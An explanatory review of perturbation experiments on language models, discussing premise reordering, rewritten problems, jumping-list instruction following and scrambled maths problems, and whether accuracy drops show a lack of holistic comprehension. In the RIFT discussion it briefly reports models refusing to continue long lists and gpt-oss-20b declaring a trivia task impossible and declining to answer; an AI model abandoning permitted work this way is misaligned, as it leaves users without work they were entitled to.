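# Sequential shortcuts or holistic comprehension in language models: what perturbation experiments can and cannot show

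## What would count as a sequential shortcut, and what as a holistic representation?

A perturbation experiment changes the text of a problem and tests whether a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, still answers it correctly. The problems are usually school mathematics, logic puzzles or short computer programs, because each has one undisputed right answer. An experimenter might shuffle the sentences, swap some of the words, or spell every word backwards. If the correct answer and the logic of the problem stay the same, the change is a *meaning-preserving perturbation*. The *accuracy drop* is the model's accuracy on the original problems minus its accuracy on the altered ones, in percentage points.

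Such drops are common, and researchers disagree about what they show. Some infer that the model was following the text step by step, with help from familiar cues, and never grasped the problem as a whole. Others think the altered text is harder to process for reasons that have little to do with understanding. To judge between these views, we need a fairly exact idea of what each kind of processing would look like and some background on how these models take in text.

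### How a language model takes in a problem

A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. The model produces an answer by predicting one token after another. Mueller (2026), in *Words, Morphemes, and Characters*, notes that tokens are usually, but not always, smaller than words. Reversing the letters of a word therefore replaces a few familiar tokens with a string of unfamiliar ones.

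Inside the model, each token has a list of numbers, a vector, that encodes what the token means in its context. The mechanism that brings in the context is called attention, and in most current chatbots it runs one way. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a simplified formula for the result at position $i$:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector for token $j$, and the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is larger the more similar tokens $i$ and $j$ are. The condition $j \le i$ is what makes this *one-way attention*: a token can draw on itself and on earlier tokens, never on later ones. (The model computes all the positions of a given text in parallel, so "one-way" describes where information can flow, not the timing.)

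Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the consequence with the words "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where "it" could refer to the chicken or the road. The next words, "was too tired" or "was too wide", show which one is meant, but they come too late to change the vector for "it". Later tokens can attend to earlier states but cannot update them (Ok and Lee, 2026, *Lost in the Prompt Order*), so the ambiguity has to be resolved at a later token.

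*Chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, supplies many such later tokens. Each comes after the full problem and can draw on every sentence in it, including a crucial fact stated last. A model can therefore combine information from the whole problem before it answers, even though one-way attention limits what the early tokens can encode.

An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, anyone can download and inspect. With a closed model such as GPT-5.4, outsiders can mostly only enter text and read the output. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), open-weight models lag less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Outside researchers looking for a representation inside a model are therefore usually studying one that is somewhat behind the best.

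### One problem, worked two ways

In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) rewrote problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems, with the sentences in a different order. In the original order of one problem, a man called Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, uses half of the remaining bills to pay for something, triples his money, and changes everything into $5 bills. The task is to work out how many $5 bills he has.

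A solver can answer this without any idea of what happened to Thomas, by keeping a running total and using each sentence only to pick the next operation. $1,000 in twenties is 50 bills. "Loses 10" means subtract, which leaves 40. "Half" leaves 20, "triples" gives 60, and swapping twenties for fives multiplies by four, which gives 240.

The other way is to build a model of the situation. The solver represents a visit to the bank, a journey home, a payment, a tripling and an exchange, and assigns each quantity to one of those events. The solver also keeps track of what Thomas is carrying, and so counts the 10 lost bills as twenties, not fives. The arithmetic again gives 240. Psychologists have described both strategies in people. On the original text, both methods give the same steps and the same result, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the solver used.

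Now suppose the sentence about the loss moves to the end, after the exchange into fives: "He lost 10 bills while getting home." The running total, kept in sentence order, goes 50, 25, 75, 300, 290. The solver with a model of the situation still gets 240, because it subtracts the loss before the payment, which happened after the journey home.

Chen and colleagues gave both versions to two OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo) and two Google models (Gemini 1.0 Pro and PaLM 2-L). All four solved the original and failed the reordered one. In the response printed in the paper, the model works through the sentences in the order given and ends at 290. These models are far behind the strongest ones of late 2026, but the response is still a very clear example of the behaviour.

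A *sequential shortcut* is a rule that processes the text in the order given and relies on familiar cues, so it fails when the order or the cues change. A *holistic representation* is an internal state that encodes how all the parts of a problem relate, whatever order they were given in.

The answer 290 does not quite prove that the model used a shortcut. A model could also reach 290 by building a full timeline, wrongly taking the last sentence to describe the last event, and then reasoning correctly from that timeline. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) makes the general point that a model may fail to derive a conclusion from its representation of a problem, or may have constructed a different representation to begin with. It adds that comparing answers to two versions of a problem does not by itself show which of these happened.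 Strictly speaking, a timeline that goes wrong whenever the sentences move is not holistic in the sense just defined, since it depends on their order. But a model that has one event out of place is very different from a model that has no timeline, and both get the same accuracy score.

### Three claims that often travel together

People who say that a model uses sequential shortcuts usually mean that it processes text in order, relies on cues that merely correlate with the answer, and never forms an integrated representation. Any one of these three claims can be true while the other two are false.

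A careful reader could go through the reordered Thomas problem strictly from left to right, without rereading, and sketch a timeline as she goes. At the last sentence, she would add the loss of the bills between the bank and the front door. Her processing would be sequential, but she would have relied on no dubious cue and her picture of the events would be complete. Ordinary reading is at least somewhat like this. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) argues that people understand language with limited working memory and a strong bias towards recent words, so they cannot feasibly rework the whole interpretation at every word. If that is right, reading in order does not count against a reader's comprehension.

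The claim about order has a weak and a strong version for language models. The weak version is that information flows only forward, which one-way attention guarantees by design in good and bad models alike. The strong version is that models tend to *use* facts in the order they receive them. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Verbalization*, conjecture that training on human text instils this habit. They distinguish the order in which a problem presents its facts (*presentation order*) from the order in which a solution needs them (*order of use*). The two orders match in the original Thomas problem but not in the reordered one. Such a habit would be a handicap, but a model could have it and still form an integrated picture, perhaps by using a longer chain of thought.

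Someone can also rely on a cue despite having understood the problem. An exam candidate who has read a problem twice, back and forth, and could draw its timeline may still tick the roundest number when she has ten seconds left. Something similar may happen in models. Jiang and Zhai described people standing in a line and asked yes/no questions about who stood where, with "yes" correct half the time. When the wording was "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 answered 70.9% of the prompts in their original form correctly and said "yes" to 78%. It answered 93.1% correctly when the same underlying problems were worded with "in front of" and "behind", so the choice of words was biasing its answers.

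In a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, Jiang and Zhai could still read the correct answer from the internal values for short lines of people, even though the model's output was biased. This is only suggestive evidence of a holistic representation, since an answer contains much less information than a representation of the whole line. But it shows that a model can contain the relevant information and still give a wrong output. *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (2024) points to evidence that people also fall back on incomplete, "good-enough" analysis of sentences when the mental load is high, and warns against treating every heuristic in a model as a flaw.

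The claim most people care about, that a model never integrates, can also be true by itself. Jiang and Zhai's test contains an example. Suppose that Amy is in front of Bob, Bob is in front of Carl, and Carl is in front of Dan. Is Amy in front of Dan? The questions always concern the two people at the ends of the line, so a model only needs to find the one sentence that mentions Amy. If she is in front of somebody there, she must be at the head of the line, and the answer is yes. This rule works whatever order the sentences come in, and it is more than a correlation, because it cannot fail as long as the questions are about the ends. Yet a model that uses it never has to work out the whole line. Reshuffling the sentences and names changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points, which is what one would expect whether a model understood the line or applied this rule.

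### The disputed inference

The argument from an accuracy drop to a lack of understanding has roughly this form:

1. Comprehending a problem does not depend on its wording or on the order of its sentences.
2. The model's accuracy fell when an experimenter changed the wording or the order and kept the meaning.
3. So the model did not comprehend the problem.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguise competition mathematics in 13 ways. They argue that a model which truly understands the concepts should be resilient to surface changes, and they conclude from the performance drops in open-weight models that these models' reasoning is overfit to standard formatting and sequential presentation. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tests whether models understand computer programs by altering the inputs and by rewriting the code without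 changing what it does. It reports a substantial drop for GPT-5.2, but it concludes only that the models lack robustness and leaves the cause to future work, which seems right given such evidence.

Step 1 is plausible as a rough generalisation about people. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) draws on linguistics and cognitive science to describe human comprehension as fundamentally robust to variation in the text. But this robustness has limits, since Chen and colleagues cite studies in which people, too, reason better when the premises come in a convenient order.

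The larger gap lies between steps 2 and 3. The conclusion follows only if nothing else that affects the answer changed along with the wording or order, and this premise usually goes unstated. A perturbation that preserves meaning keeps the right answer the same, but it can change the work needed to reach it. In the Thomas problem, moving one sentence means the solver must also infer from "while getting home" that the loss belongs earlier in the story. A solver could understand both versions on most attempts and still make more mistakes on the second.

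*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses test problems with a single numerical answer. It argues that any change in accuracy under a meaning-preserving perturbation therefore reflects fragility, not disagreement about the correct answer. Using such problems does rule out that disagreement, but calling a drop in accuracy "fragility" doesn't explain why it happens.

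Jiang and Zhai use Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, what a system is able to do, and *performance*, what it does on a given occasion under given conditions. Under their demanding standard, a competent model must answer correctly in every equivalent presentation of a question. A model that fails is unreliable, but they say explicitly that the failure does not show what inside the model caused it.

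At least five things other than missing comprehension could produce a drop in accuracy. First, the model may have to recover the original problem from the altered text, which takes extra work and adds chances for error, as when Golikov and colleagues tell a model to unscramble a problem and then solve it. Second, each token can attend only to earlier text, so reordering can put some tokens before facts relevant to them, and their vectors then contain nothing about those facts. Third, a long stretch of earlier working may draw attention away from the current step. Fourth, the model may handle the format badly because it saw few examples in training. Fifth, answers can flip in both directions between two versions of a problem, so a small net difference may be due to chance.

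These explanations can be true at the same time, and the one based on one-way attention partly agrees with the claim that the model never integrates the facts. If a token's vector contains nothing about a later fact, the model has not integrated that fact at that token. A lower score doesn't show whether the model integrates the facts in the tokens that follow the whole problem.

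## Does accuracy depend on the order in which a problem is presented?

In most published tests, changing the order in which a problem is presented changes accuracy, sometimes by a wide margin. The evidence comes from logic puzzles with shuffled rules, mathematics problems with rearranged sentences, and lists of trivia questions that a model must answer out of sequence. Some of these results support the strong claim that models tend to use facts in the order they receive them. They are much weaker evidence on whether a model can form a picture of a whole problem, and a good part of the largest reported drop in accuracy was not caused by reordering.

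### Shuffled rules and shuffled stories

The Thomas problem comes from the second of two experiments by Chen and colleagues. In the first, which used logic problems, the model received facts about someone called Alice ("Alice is duve") and rules using invented words ("If fum, then vide"), and had to prove step by step a conclusion that always followed from them. It needed only one simple kind of inference: if P then Q; P; therefore Q. An answer counted as correct only if every step of the proof was valid.

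A program generated the problems, so the researchers knew the exact order of use. They measured how far the presentation order agreed with it using a statistic called Kendall's tau. Take every pair of rules, and count the pairs that stand in the same relative order in both sequences ($C$) and the pairs that stand in opposite orders ($D$). Then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Rules listed in the order of the proof have $\tau = 1$, rules in the reverse order have $\tau = -1$, and rules in an order unrelated to the proof have a value near 0. The proofs used between 4 and 12 rules, with 200 problems for each length. Each problem had 15 versions, one for each combination of five orders and 0, 5 or 10 irrelevant rules. The table gives the percentage of correct proofs for the longest problems, without irrelevant rules.

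| Model | $\tau = 1$ (forward) | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 0$ | $\tau = -0.5$ | $\tau = -1$ (backward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four models were most accurate with the forward order. PaLM 2-L's accuracy fell by 30.5 points when the rules were listed in reverse. With 12 rules, the two weakest models did poorly even in the best order and almost never succeeded in any other. On shorter proofs, changing the order could lower their accuracy from over 65% to below 25%. Irrelevant rules increased the effect of order in GPT-4-turbo and PaLM 2-L, the two models that Chen and colleagues tested with them.

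The forward order would be easier for any solver, since the next rule it needs is always further down the page. After a shuffle, the solver has to search the whole list at each step, and one mistake makes the proof invalid. The extra searching alone could therefore explain the drop in accuracy.

The models' errors are more informative. When the rules were listed in backward rather than forward order, the share of GPT-4-turbo's proofs that failed because the model invented a fact rose from 1.5% to 12.5%, and PaLM 2-L's share rose from 8.5% to 30%. Chen and colleagues think the models tend to use the rules in the order listed, and make up a fact when the next rule doesn't yet apply. A solver who merely found the search difficult would be more likely to overlook a rule or give up, so the invented facts do look like the result of a sequential habit.

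GPT-4-turbo's results don't fit a simple version of that habit. It scored 84.0% on the backward list and 76.0% on the list with $\tau = 0.5$, whereas a model that used the rules strictly in the order given should do worst on the backward list and only a little worse than its best at $\tau = 0.5$. With 200 problems per cell, a gap of 8 points is only just outside what chance would produce, but GPT-4-turbo generally did better on backward lists than on shuffled ones in the experiment. Chen and colleagues suggest that a backward list suits backward chaining, a method that starts from the conclusion, finds a rule that would yield it, and then looks for whatever that rule requires. If so, the order in which a problem's rules are used depends on the method, and a model that can benefit from either direction is doing something more flexible than using the rules in the order listed.

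They also tested a rival explanation, that models overlook whatever is in the middle of a long text. PaLM 2-L's accuracy hardly changed when they moved the relevant rules to the beginning, middle or end of the list. This is not very surprising, because the problems were under 300 tokens long.

The second experiment, R-GSM, uses 220 pairs of word problems. Each pair has a GSM8K problem of at least five sentences and a version that keeps the last sentence in place and rearranges the others. Accuracy fell on the rearranged versions, from 94.1% to 85.0% for GPT-4-turbo, from 86.4% to 79.5% for PaLM 2-L, from 80.5% to 69.1% for Gemini 1.0 Pro and from 67.3% to 51.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

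These drops in accuracy on R-GSM probably overstate the effect of an ordinary reordering. To find candidates for rewriting, the researchers tried possible orders of a problem's sentences until one made a model fail, and they used that order if it preserved the answer.

The published percentages allow a *paired comparison*, which scores the same problem in both versions and counts the changes in each direction. GPT-4-turbo solved 207 of the 220 original problems. After the reordering, it lost 21 of those and gained 1 that it had previously got wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo lost 52 and gained 18. Reordering evidently helps a weak model fairly often, even in a collection built by searching for failures. The imbalance for GPT-4-turbo is too large to be chance, although the search for failures would also tilt the count toward losses.

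Chen and colleagues also sorted the errors on reordered problems that a model had solved in their original form. The largest category they could name was ignoring the order of events in time, as with Thomas's lost bills, which made up 45% of GPT-4-turbo's errors and between 22% and 35% of the other models'. In another category, the model needed a quantity that had not yet appeared in the text. For example, one problem gives the number of gerbils in terms of the number of fish, and the reordered version mentions the fish later. GPT-3.5-turbo instead used the number of rabbits, which it had just calculated. Together these two categories cover 60% of GPT-4-turbo's errors but less than half of any other model's. Some of the remaining errors may have a similar cause, since in one of them the model starts to compute a probability when the figure it needs is in the next sentence.

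Rearranging a story may also change its meaning. *DIMSUM* (2025) argues that in natural language, unlike formal logic, the structure of a text affects what follows from it. It gives an example in which, it claims, rearranging the clauses would lead most native English speakers to different conclusions. Chen and colleagues did check by hand that the correct answers stayed the same. But readers normally take the order of sentences as evidence about the order of events, and a model that does so has learned something true about English. The order of a list of logical rules carries no such information. The logic experiment is therefore better evidence than R-GSM, although R-GSM has more memorable examples.

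All four models date from 2023 or early 2024, and newer ones do far better on at least one related task. In Jiang and Zhai's test about people in a line, GPT-5.4 with medium or high reasoning effort was about 99% accurate on shuffled descriptions of lines of 4 to 1,024 people. It began to fail at 2,048 people, where with high effort it was 94.0% accurate on one presentation and 65.0% on an equivalent one that had some sentences reworded as well as reshuffled.

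This does not show that the order effect in proofs has disappeared, because a question about the two ends of the line needs only one well-chosen sentence, while a proof needs a dozen rules in the right sequence. The tiny effect of reshuffling in Jiang and Zhai's test does not show it either, because their original lists were already in random order, whereas Chen and colleagues compared random orders with the ideal one.

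### Problems rewritten to match their solutions

If problems are harder when the order of presentation differs from the order of use, they should become easier when the two orders match. Zhou and colleagues tested this prediction on mathematics, after a pilot study with Befunge, an obscure programming language.

The simplest Befunge program is a single row of symbols, in which arrows set the direction the computer reads. The symbols are therefore used in an exact order, which can be the reverse of their order on the page. Letters inside quotation marks go one by one onto a stack, a pile from which the program can take only the top item. Each comma prints the top item, and @ ends the program. So `>"foo",,,@` reads from left to right and prints "oof". The program `<@,,"bar"` starts at the left edge, turns left, re-enters from the right end, and prints "ba".

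GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to predict the output of 200 random programs for each of five patterns of movement. It was most accurate on programs that ran only from left to right, followed by those that ran right and then turned back. It was much less accurate on programs that started from the right-hand end or crossed the row several times. Solved examples in the prompt improved its accuracy.

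The patterns contained different programs, however, so this compared different tasks rather than two versions of one task. Leftward programs also require the model to remember that the row wraps around and to read words backwards, which is awkward for a model that receives several letters as one token. The order of the output does favour Zhou and colleagues' reading. Because of the stack, the easy left-to-right programs print their letters in reverse, while purely leftward ones print them as they appear on the page. The difficulty therefore seems to have come from following the execution rather than producing the output.

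For the mathematics test, GPT-4o first listed each problem's conditions and numbers in the order in which the correct solution used them. It then rewrote the problem to present these items in that order or in reverse, seeing the list but not the solution. The researchers chose only problems that had at least three such items and whose original wording did not already follow the solution's order.

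GPT-3.5-turbo, the weakest of the three models, worked on easier problems from GSM8K and a competition collection called MATH. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on the AIME, a demanding American mathematics exam. Each model attempted each problem up to 15 times. One score recorded whether any attempt was right, and the other recorded whether most were.

Rewriting a problem to follow the order of its solution raised the majority score in all four of these pairings. Some AIME problems that a model had failed on every attempt also became solvable. Reversing the order had a smaller effect than aligning it, and GPT-4o on the AIME and GPT-3.5-turbo on MATH scored slightly higher on the reversed problems than on the originals. When DeepSeek-R1, which writes long chains of thought, worked on MATH and the AIME under various length limits, its any-attempt score was highest on aligned problems and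 lowest on reversed ones, but its majority score hardly differed across the three versions.

The asymmetry may arise because every original problem was already in a different order from its solution, so reversing it could reduce accuracy less. Still, a solver that depended heavily on presentation order should be less accurate on a complete reversal than on a partial mismatch, and in two of the pairings the models were not.

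A more serious difficulty is that the new order may itself be a hint, since it comes from someone who has already solved the problem. On the AIME, much of the work is deciding which condition to start from, and the rewritten problem partly reveals this. Hiding the solution from the rewriter keeps the calculations out of the new text, but the order still conveys the plan. A mathematician who fully understood the original might also get further with such a hint. The improvement is therefore weak evidence for a sequential habit, especially where a model goes from no correct attempts to some.

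Zhou and colleagues expected alignment to help DeepSeek-R1 most under the tightest length limits, by saving it work, but the benefit was not largest there. Neither interpretation easily explains this result, since a useful hint should also save work.

To back up their conjecture that models pick up a habit of following presentation order from human text, they looked for the habit where there was no real mathematics to interfere. They generated text that resembles a maths problem and replaced its nouns with made-up words from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, such as "plumbus" and "fleeb". Twelve models each tried to answer 300 of these unanswerable questions. The researchers compared the order of the odd words in the question, $O_p$, with their order in the model's response, $O_r$:

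$$\text{flexibility} = \frac{\text{edit distance}(O_p, O_r)}{\max(|O_p|, |O_r|)}$$

Each score is the edit distance between two sequences, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. A model that repeats the words once each in their original order scores 0. The scores ranged from 0.425 for Mixtral 8x7B to 0.788 for a Qwen3 reasoning model. Models that departed more from the order of the question tended to rank better on LMArena, a public leaderboard, with a correlation of 0.87.

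The score is flawed because repeating words raises it, even when their order doesn't change. Zhou and colleagues mention that if the question has words in the order *abc* and the response has *aabbcc*, the score is 0.5. A response that mentions each word $m$ times in the original order scores $1 - 1/m$, so four mentions give 0.75, about what DeepSeek-R1 scored (0.758). Zhou and colleagues consider the objection that reasoning models score well because they write more, and they reply that dividing by length corrects for this, but the score still rises with repetition. Models that reason at length keep returning to the same terms and also tend to rank high, so some of the correlation, perhaps most of it, could reflect length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an exception to the pattern, since it ranked 21st for coding with a score of 0.559, while Llama 3.3 70B ranked 87th with 0.590.

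Zhou and colleagues had three open-weight models put the conditions of each problem in a better order before solving it, which should help if the order of the text is the main obstacle. On MATH, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 29.6% to 24.1% for Mixtral, and stayed at 59.3% for Gemma 3. Extra training on misordered problems also had mixed effects. The researchers suspect that the initial order has already shaped the model's internal representation by the time the conditions are rearranged, and that rearranging them cannot fully repair it.

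Order does affect a model's internal representations, but this need not be a defect. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied 16 open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A typical problem states that F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, adds some irrelevant equations of the same kind, and asks for G(F(3)). Each model was given 100 problems in each of three settings, with each problem in 50 orders. Tao then measured how distinctly a model's internal values separated one order from another, relative to the differences between problems. Models that separated the orders more sharply tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations of 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in the three settings, perhaps because information about an equation's position helps a model look it up. The models were small and some were related, and in the hardest setting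 the result became inconclusive once Tao controlled for model size. Still, the correlations count against the idea that a model must represent every ordering of a problem alike in order to understand it.

### Following jumps through a list

The largest drops come from a test that contains no reasoning problem in the usual sense. Jaffe, Reicin and Choi (2026), in *RIFT*, gave six open-weight models numbered lists of trivia questions adapted from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The lists had between 10 and 300 questions, and 155 on average. Each question ended with an instruction that said which one to answer next. In a linear list, question 1 led to question 2, question 2 to question 3, and so on. In a jumping list, question $i$ led to question

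$$(i + k) \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the number of questions, $k$ is a fixed jump, and "mod" means that the count starts again from the beginning when it passes the end. The jump and the number of questions must have no common factor. With ten questions and a jump of three, the path is 1, 4, 7, 10, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, which covers the whole list. With a jump of four it would be 1, 5, 9, 3, 7 and then 1 again, so the model would never reach the even-numbered questions.

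The model had to return a comma-separated list of answers, which the researchers compared with the correct list position by position. They also asked each question by itself to find out how many the model could answer at all. The next table shows mean accuracy in per cent and losses in percentage points.

| Model | Single questions | Linear list | Jumping list | Lost to the list | Lost to the jumps |
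|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8 | 55.1 | 13.9 | 29.7 | 41.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.3 | 17.8 | 4.9 | 55.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 80.5 | 51.9 | 9.3 | 28.6 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 75.3 | 40.0 | 2.4 | 35.3 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 67.1 | 34.4 | 8.3 | 32.7 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 55.7 | 27.2 | 1.8 | 28.5 | 25.5 |

Jaffe and colleagues conclude that current models treat instruction following as "a sequential pattern rather than a reasoning skill". Their headline figure, a drop of up to 72%, compares jumping lists with single questions, so it reflects both the change from one question to a long list and the change from a straight path to a jumping one.

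Accuracy for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models from OpenAI, fell by about 71 points in total. Presenting the problem as a list, with everything still in order, accounted for about 30 of those points, and adding the jumps accounted for the other 41. In three of the six models, the list alone lowered accuracy more than the jumps did. The difference was most extreme for gpt-oss-20b, partly because it had so little accuracy left to lose when the jumps were added.

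Scoring by position means that a small slip can greatly lower the score. If a model knows every answer in a linear list of 155 questions but skips the fortieth, it gets credit for only the first 39 answers, because each later one is a place too early and counts as wrong. It scores 25% despite giving 154 correct answers. Jaffe and colleagues report that most failures on linear lists were slips of this kind, such as a skipped or repeated question. Across the six models, between 33% and 60% of the wrong answers occurred because the model answered the wrong question.

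The same thing can happen in a jumping list. Suppose that on the ten-question path above, the model misreads one instruction and goes from question 7 to question 9 instead of question 10. If it makes no other mistakes, it will answer questions 1, 4, 7, 9, 2, 5 and 8, then stop as instructed. It earns three points out of ten despite following all but one of the instructions.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Assume that a model has a fixed chance $s$ of losing its place at each question, and that it gets no credit afterwards. On a list of $n$ questions, the share of positions it reaches before a slip is on average

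$$\frac{1 - (1-s)^n}{n\,s}$$

If we multiply this by the 84.8% of questions that gpt-oss-120b can answer and set $n = 155$, a slip rate of 0.6% per question gives an accuracy of about 55%, as on the linear lists, and a slip rate of 4% gives about 14%, as on the jumping lists. The real pattern is messier. The lists varied in length, and the median score on jumping lists was only 2.9%, so in many runs the model must have lost its place almost at once. But the calculation suggests that accuracy could fall from 55% to 14% even if the model follows about 96 of every 100 jumps correctly. On these assumptions, the jumps make slips six or seven times as frequent, which is a large effect of order, but the model can still depart from the order of the text.

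The instructions also made it hard for a model to keep track of its place, because they barred it from analysing the task, second-guessing itself, or outputting anything but the list of answers. The "Instruct" versions of Qwen3 had no separate chain of thought in which to note where they were. The "Thinking" versions did, and the one with 4 billion parameters scored 8.3% on jumping lists, compared with 2.4% for the 30-billion-parameter Instruct version. The models with a chain of thought still failed most of the time. On long lists they looped, wrongly concluded that they had finished, or refused to go on. In one case gpt-oss-20b got stuck on a jazz musician's nickname, concluded that the task was impossible and declined to answer. A refusal scores zero, the same as a failed attempt.

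Better instructions solve only part of the problem. *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models* (Reicin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis by one of the RIFT researchers, tested prompts that told the model to plan first, supplied the whole path, or asked the model to write out the path itself. With these more structured prompts, coverage, the share of required steps that a model attempts, rose from about 21% to about 90%, but accuracy rose only from about 2% to about 22%.

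So the models had been abandoning most of the list, which explains the empty positions. But when they stopped abandoning it, they still got most of their answers wrong or put them in the wrong place. Reicin also found that models did about 17% better with a path they had written themselves than with one in the same format supplied in the prompt. If working out the order were the only difficulty, the supplied path should have helped at least as much. Writing out the path may help a model keep its place, but the comparison doesn't establish why it helps.

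It is also unclear how a holistic representation would help here. The trivia questions are unrelated, so there is no overall situation to grasp, and the model only has to keep track of its place through dozens of jumps. People who understand every question in a quiz would probably lose their place too if they had to answer 155 of them this way without taking notes. RIFT shows that jumps make these models lose track much more often, but it cannot show whether they understand a ten-sentence story.

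### Orders that help

Several experiments have found that departing from the most natural order of a text can improve accuracy, whereas a purely sequential reader should become less accurate with any such departure. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested models on problems designed to provoke fallacies that a psychological theory predicts in people. Reversing the order of the premises significantly reduced these fallacies in most of the models.

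The direction of the effect can also vary between models. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences that combine a generalisation that has exceptions, such as "birds fly", with a more specific premise, such as "Tweety is a bird". When the prompt contained no worked examples, models usually did better on the basic inference with the specific premise first. With worked examples, they often did better with the generalisation first. In a variant of the task that reasons backwards from a missing property, putting the specific premise first helped GPT-4o models and hurt GPT-4 Turbo. These problems have only two premises, so there is little to search for or remember in either order. The models seem to have responded better to particular phrasings, which a general tendency to read from left to right would not predict.

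The most detailed evidence comes from *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026). Its puzzles consist of either/or statements such as "Anna attends or Ben doesn't attend (or both)", and the task is to decide whether all the statements can be true together. Each statement can be read as an if-then rule. In this example, if Anna doesn't attend, Ben doesn't either. A solver can therefore work through the puzzle by following chains of these rules.

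Four open-weight reasoning models, including gpt-oss-120b, received each puzzle's statements either in random order or in the order in which a program had constructed the puzzle, which tends to keep related statements together. The order made a statistically significant difference in all four families of puzzles. In one family, though, the models did better with the random order. Those puzzles tie groups of people together, so that, for example, Ben comes if and only if Anna does. Each tie takes two either/or statements to express, so one would expect placing the two side by side to help. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that neighbouring statements can form a misleading local pattern, which leads a model to commit to the wrong structure too early. This explanation was made after the fact, and it doesn't quite fit their remark that the models identified these ties correctly in the construction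 order.

Another family of puzzles tests sequential processing more directly. Statements about one group of guests all have the form "at least one of these two attends", and statements about a second group all have the form "at least one of these two stays away". The one exception is a bridging statement, which requires that a certain guest from the first group stays away or a certain guest from the second attends. A solver who goes through the list in order will tend to invite everyone in the first group and no one in the second. The bridging statement contradicts these choices, and the later it appears, the more choices the solver has to revise.

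Moving the bridging statement along the list made no significant difference to accuracy. Es-sebbani and colleagues think this is probably because many of the models began their chain of thought by restating the puzzle as an unordered set of constraints. With only ten puzzles per setting, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. But if the models processed the puzzle strictly in sequence, accuracy should clearly depend on where the statement appears. The results don't show this, apparently because the models could rearrange the problem before trying to solve it.

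## Does failure on scrambled text show a failure to reason?

Failure on scrambled text doesn't by itself show a failure to reason. A model that has to unscramble a problem before solving it can go wrong at either stage, and a wrong final answer doesn't show which. The central case is the Robust Reasoning Benchmark of Golikov and colleagues, where open-weight models that do well on the original problems got nothing right on some of the scrambled ones. Golikov and colleagues take this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but miscopied letters, broken-up tokens, refusals and answers cut off by the length limit could produce much the same result.

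### Thirteen disguises

The benchmark uses AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare. A program rewrites each problem using one of 13 rules. Every rule is reversible, so the scrambled text and the rule together contain all the information in the original.

| Transformation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Word reversal | The words run in reverse order: "Find the sum" becomes "sum the Find" |
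| Sentence reversal | The sentences run in reverse order, so the question usually comes first |
| Split and swap | The halves of each word change places: "three" becomes "reeth" |
| Letter reversal | Each word runs backwards: "three" becomes "eerht" |
| Interleaving by symbol | The symbols of a second problem alternate with those of the first: "sum" and "dog" become "sduomg" |
| Interleaving by word | The words of two problems alternate: "Find Toss the a sum coin" |
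| Interleaving by line | Pieces of up to 60 symbols alternate, each with a tag that names its problem |
| Opposites | Some terms take on other meanings, which a block in the middle of the text defines |
| Wrappers | Another remapping of terms, also with its definitions in the middle |
| Rail fence | The text zigzags diagonally across several rows, with dots in the gaps |
| Rectangle | The text runs clockwise around the edge of a rectangle full of dots |
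| Horizontal snake | The text runs right along the first row, left along the second, and so on |
| Vertical snake | The text runs down the first column, up the second, and so on |

The prompt explains the scrambling rule in plain English and tells the model to recover the original problem and then solve it. For the interleaved texts, the model must solve only the first of the two problems. Some of the decoding is still fiddly, because the program treats any run of symbols between two spaces as a word and so scrambles formulas too. Letter reversal, for example, turns `\frac{1}{2}` into `}2{}1{carf\`. Golikov and colleagues assume that people would decode such texts easily, but they did not test this.

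The eight models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were leading closed models in early 2026. The open-weight models included Qwen3-30B Thinking, Nvidia's Nemotron-7B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller model trained on R1's output). The 2024 exam has only 30 problems, so a score such as 98% is possible only if a model attempts each problem more than once. Repeated attempts reduce run-to-run noise, but the results still come from a small set of problems.

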